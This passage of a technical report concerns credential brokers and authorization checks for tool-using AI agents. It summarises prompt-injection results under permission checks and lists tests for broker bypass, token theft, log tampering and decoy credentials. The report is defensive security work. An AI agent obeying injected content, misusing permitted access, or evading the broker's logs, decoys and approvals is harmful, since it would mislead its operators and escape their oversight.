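A confused deputy acts within its authority, but Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checks only whether the token permits an action. It must have blocked the attack only because the attacker wanted an action that the narrower token didn't permit. Such a broker would stop a planted comment from making an agent delete a Jira project, but not from making it raise a false alert in the on-call channel.

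A typical permission is too coarse to separate legitimate use from misuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of `email.send`, which specifies neither the recipient nor the content. *PRISM* (2026) also limits agents' tools and assumes that the enforcement point is trustworthy, but it is more cautious, claiming only to reduce what an attacker can reach after an injection, not to prevent the injection itself.

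Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured how many attacks still succeed when permissions follow the user's task. Before the agent read any outside text, a language model listed the tools the task should need, and the values, such as recipients, that the request determined. Ordinary code then checked each call in recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model. The main results cover 76 tasks:

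| Check | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Permitted tools | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Permitted tools and values | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Permitted tools, values and order of calls | 2.0% | 23.2% |

In all three checked versions, the agent could freely read the user's own data. The version that checked tools and values also flagged calls for review without blocking them, so it interrupted 25.4% of ordinary tasks in total. Even the strictest checks let some attacks through, partly because a user's request often doesn't determine every value.

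These percentages may not apply to newer agents. When Shavit tried the same kind of attack on a live agent with GPT-5.2, the attack failed in all 20 runs, so the defence had nothing to stop. That is another reason to test a broker with a script in place of the model. To pass, the broker must refuse calls outside the agent's permissions. For harmful calls within those permissions, the tester records which ones the broker or the service stops and lists the rest as residual risk.

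### A test for each threat

*Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes a useful routine for checking code, which TRM Labs followed when it added HashiCorp Vault support to Infisical's open-source broker. Before an AI agent wrote the code, Bhinder wrote down what a user had to be able to do. After each meaningful change, they ran a full demonstration that included replacing a secret and checking that the new one reached the broker. Other AI agents then reviewed the code and found faults that included a token the program loaded at startup without checking, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later.

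That demonstration covers what should work, but a threat model also needs tests of what should fail. For the operations agent, the company can use separate test accounts and invented data:

| Threat | Test | Measure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of permitted access | A script sends hostile content through permitted calls | Calls that get through | Any call that a stated limit should stop |
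| TM-1, broker compromise | A tester controls one component of a test broker at a time | Keys the tester can use in an hour | More than the threat model predicts |
| TM-2, revocation failure | Revoke a token while a script is using it | Seconds until each service rejects it | Longer than the stated limit |
| TM-3, token theft | Use a copied token on another machine | Services that accept it | Any service that should check for a key or network address |
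| TM-4, approval errors | Send approvers harmless requests that look suspicious | Share they refuse | Below the company's target |
| TM-5, false justification | Send the same request with a plain reason and a persuasive one | Difference in decisions | Any difference in automatic decisions, or a clear one in human decisions |
| TM-6, combined permissions | Two test agents try to pass an invented customer record to an outside reader | Where the record arrives, and when an alert does | The record gets out without an alert |
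| TM-7, log tampering | Change and delete entries in a test log | Changes that nobody detects | Any |
| TM-8, policy engine injection | Send malformed and ambiguous names | Requests the broker approves | Any that the policy forbids |
| TM-9, workarounds during outages | Switch off each component | Credentials issued, and workarounds left behind | Any credential that the outage rules forbid, or any workaround |
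| TM-10, approver spoofing | Answer with an unregistered key | Answers the broker accepts | Any |
| TM-11, broker bypass | Try old credentials and direct connections from the agent's machine | Calls that succeed or leave no alert | Any |

In the replay test for TM-3, the tester should also use the token on the agent's own machine at the same moment as a control, because otherwise a rejection may only mean that the token has expired. Repeating the test with the token's private key, and then with the agent's workload identity, shows what a more capable thief could do.

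Approval tests should also cover the delay between approval and execution, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends for runtime checks. A tester can approve a change to a Jira ticket, edit the ticket before the broker acts, and check whether the broker asks for approval again.

Error messages also need testing, because an attacker can use detailed refusals to work out the policy. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) recommends identical messages for all refusals by a credential wallet, a separate program that holds an agent's credentials. A broker can do the same and log the real reason for engineers.

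### Revocation and outage drills

Hartman mentions three configurable revocation strategies but doesn't describe them or give target times, so the company has to measure its own revocation delay. A script can make one harmless call a second to each service while an administrator revokes the credential. The delay is the time from the revocation to the last successful call. For PostgreSQL, the script should also keep a connection open to check whether revocation closes it.

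A single drill can understate how long a revocation takes to work. If a service caches its decisions for five minutes and the revocation comes at a random moment, the delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to 300 seconds. One drill then has a 20% chance of showing a delay of under a minute. The longest delay in ten drills would average about 273 seconds, so the company should repeat the drill and record the longest result.

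In an outage drill, the tester switches off one component at a time and sends a routine request, a request that needs approval, and a call with an existing token. The results should match CB4A's rule for that component. Components can also fail while still running, so the drill should include a log that accepts entries but doesn't store them, an outdated policy, and a restart with a wrong vault password.

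The staff need testing too. An unannounced night drill shows whether the on-call engineer can find a second person to authorise emergency access, how long that takes, and whether the separate CloudWatch alarm reaches anyone. Afterwards, the company should search the agent's machine and recent Slack messages for credentials left there as a workaround.

### Decoy credentials and unmatched log entries

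Even the minimum version of CB4A includes decoys in the vault, and any access to one raises an alert and ends the session. Hartman also recommends decoys at the target services. A decoy Slack token in the operations agent's settings file should belong to a real account with no useful permissions, so that Slack recognises the token and records its use.

Decoy keys work best against thieves who try many keys. If a vault holds 200 real keys and five decoys that look the same, a thief who tries ten at random has a 22% chance of using a decoy. With 20 decoys, the chance is 62%. A thief who uses only the Slack key they came for will probably avoid the decoys, and a hijacked agent that makes only permitted requests never uses one.

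To test a decoy, someone uses it without warning the security team and measures the time until a person responds. The decoy fails if nobody responds. It also fails if backup software sets it off every night, because staff will learn to ignore the alert.

The company can test its log comparison similarly, by making 20 harmless calls across the four services with credentials the broker didn't issue. The comparison should find all 20. If it finds only the Jira and Slack calls, the company may have forgotten to turn on query logs in PostgreSQL. The tester should also stop the broker's logging for a few minutes. Ganesan proposes a regular signed "heartbeat" message, whose absence would reveal such a gap.

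### Signs of a weak threat model

Most of these signs are visible without access to the broker:

- **A residual risk of "none".** Hartman gives this for false justifications if implementers follow the specification, and "low with correct implementation" for policy engine injection. Both assume away mistakes in the code, which is where LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw came from.
- **A trusted component that nobody has tested.** A research paper can reasonably assume that its enforcement point works. A company should record who tested each trusted component and when, or rate the threats as if an attacker controlled it.
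- **A defence that the product doesn't include.** Hartman's main defence against bypass is to block direct traffic in the network, but none of CB4A's three feature levels lists it. Adversarial testing appears only in the highest level.
- **A verdict without a test.** Ganesan judges, without measurements, that his design would have blocked three of his five incidents and contained the other two. One "blocked" verdict, for a worm that published malicious packages, relies on a person refusing to approve each publication, and he lists approval fatigue as an open problem.
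- **An improvement with no realistic baseline.** A vendor could turn 8,100 and 1.5 into a 5,400-fold reduction in risk, but a company that already uses narrow service accounts would gain much less.
- **Ratings with no date or trigger for review.** A new model, tool or connected service can change what an attacker can do, even if nobody changes the broker.
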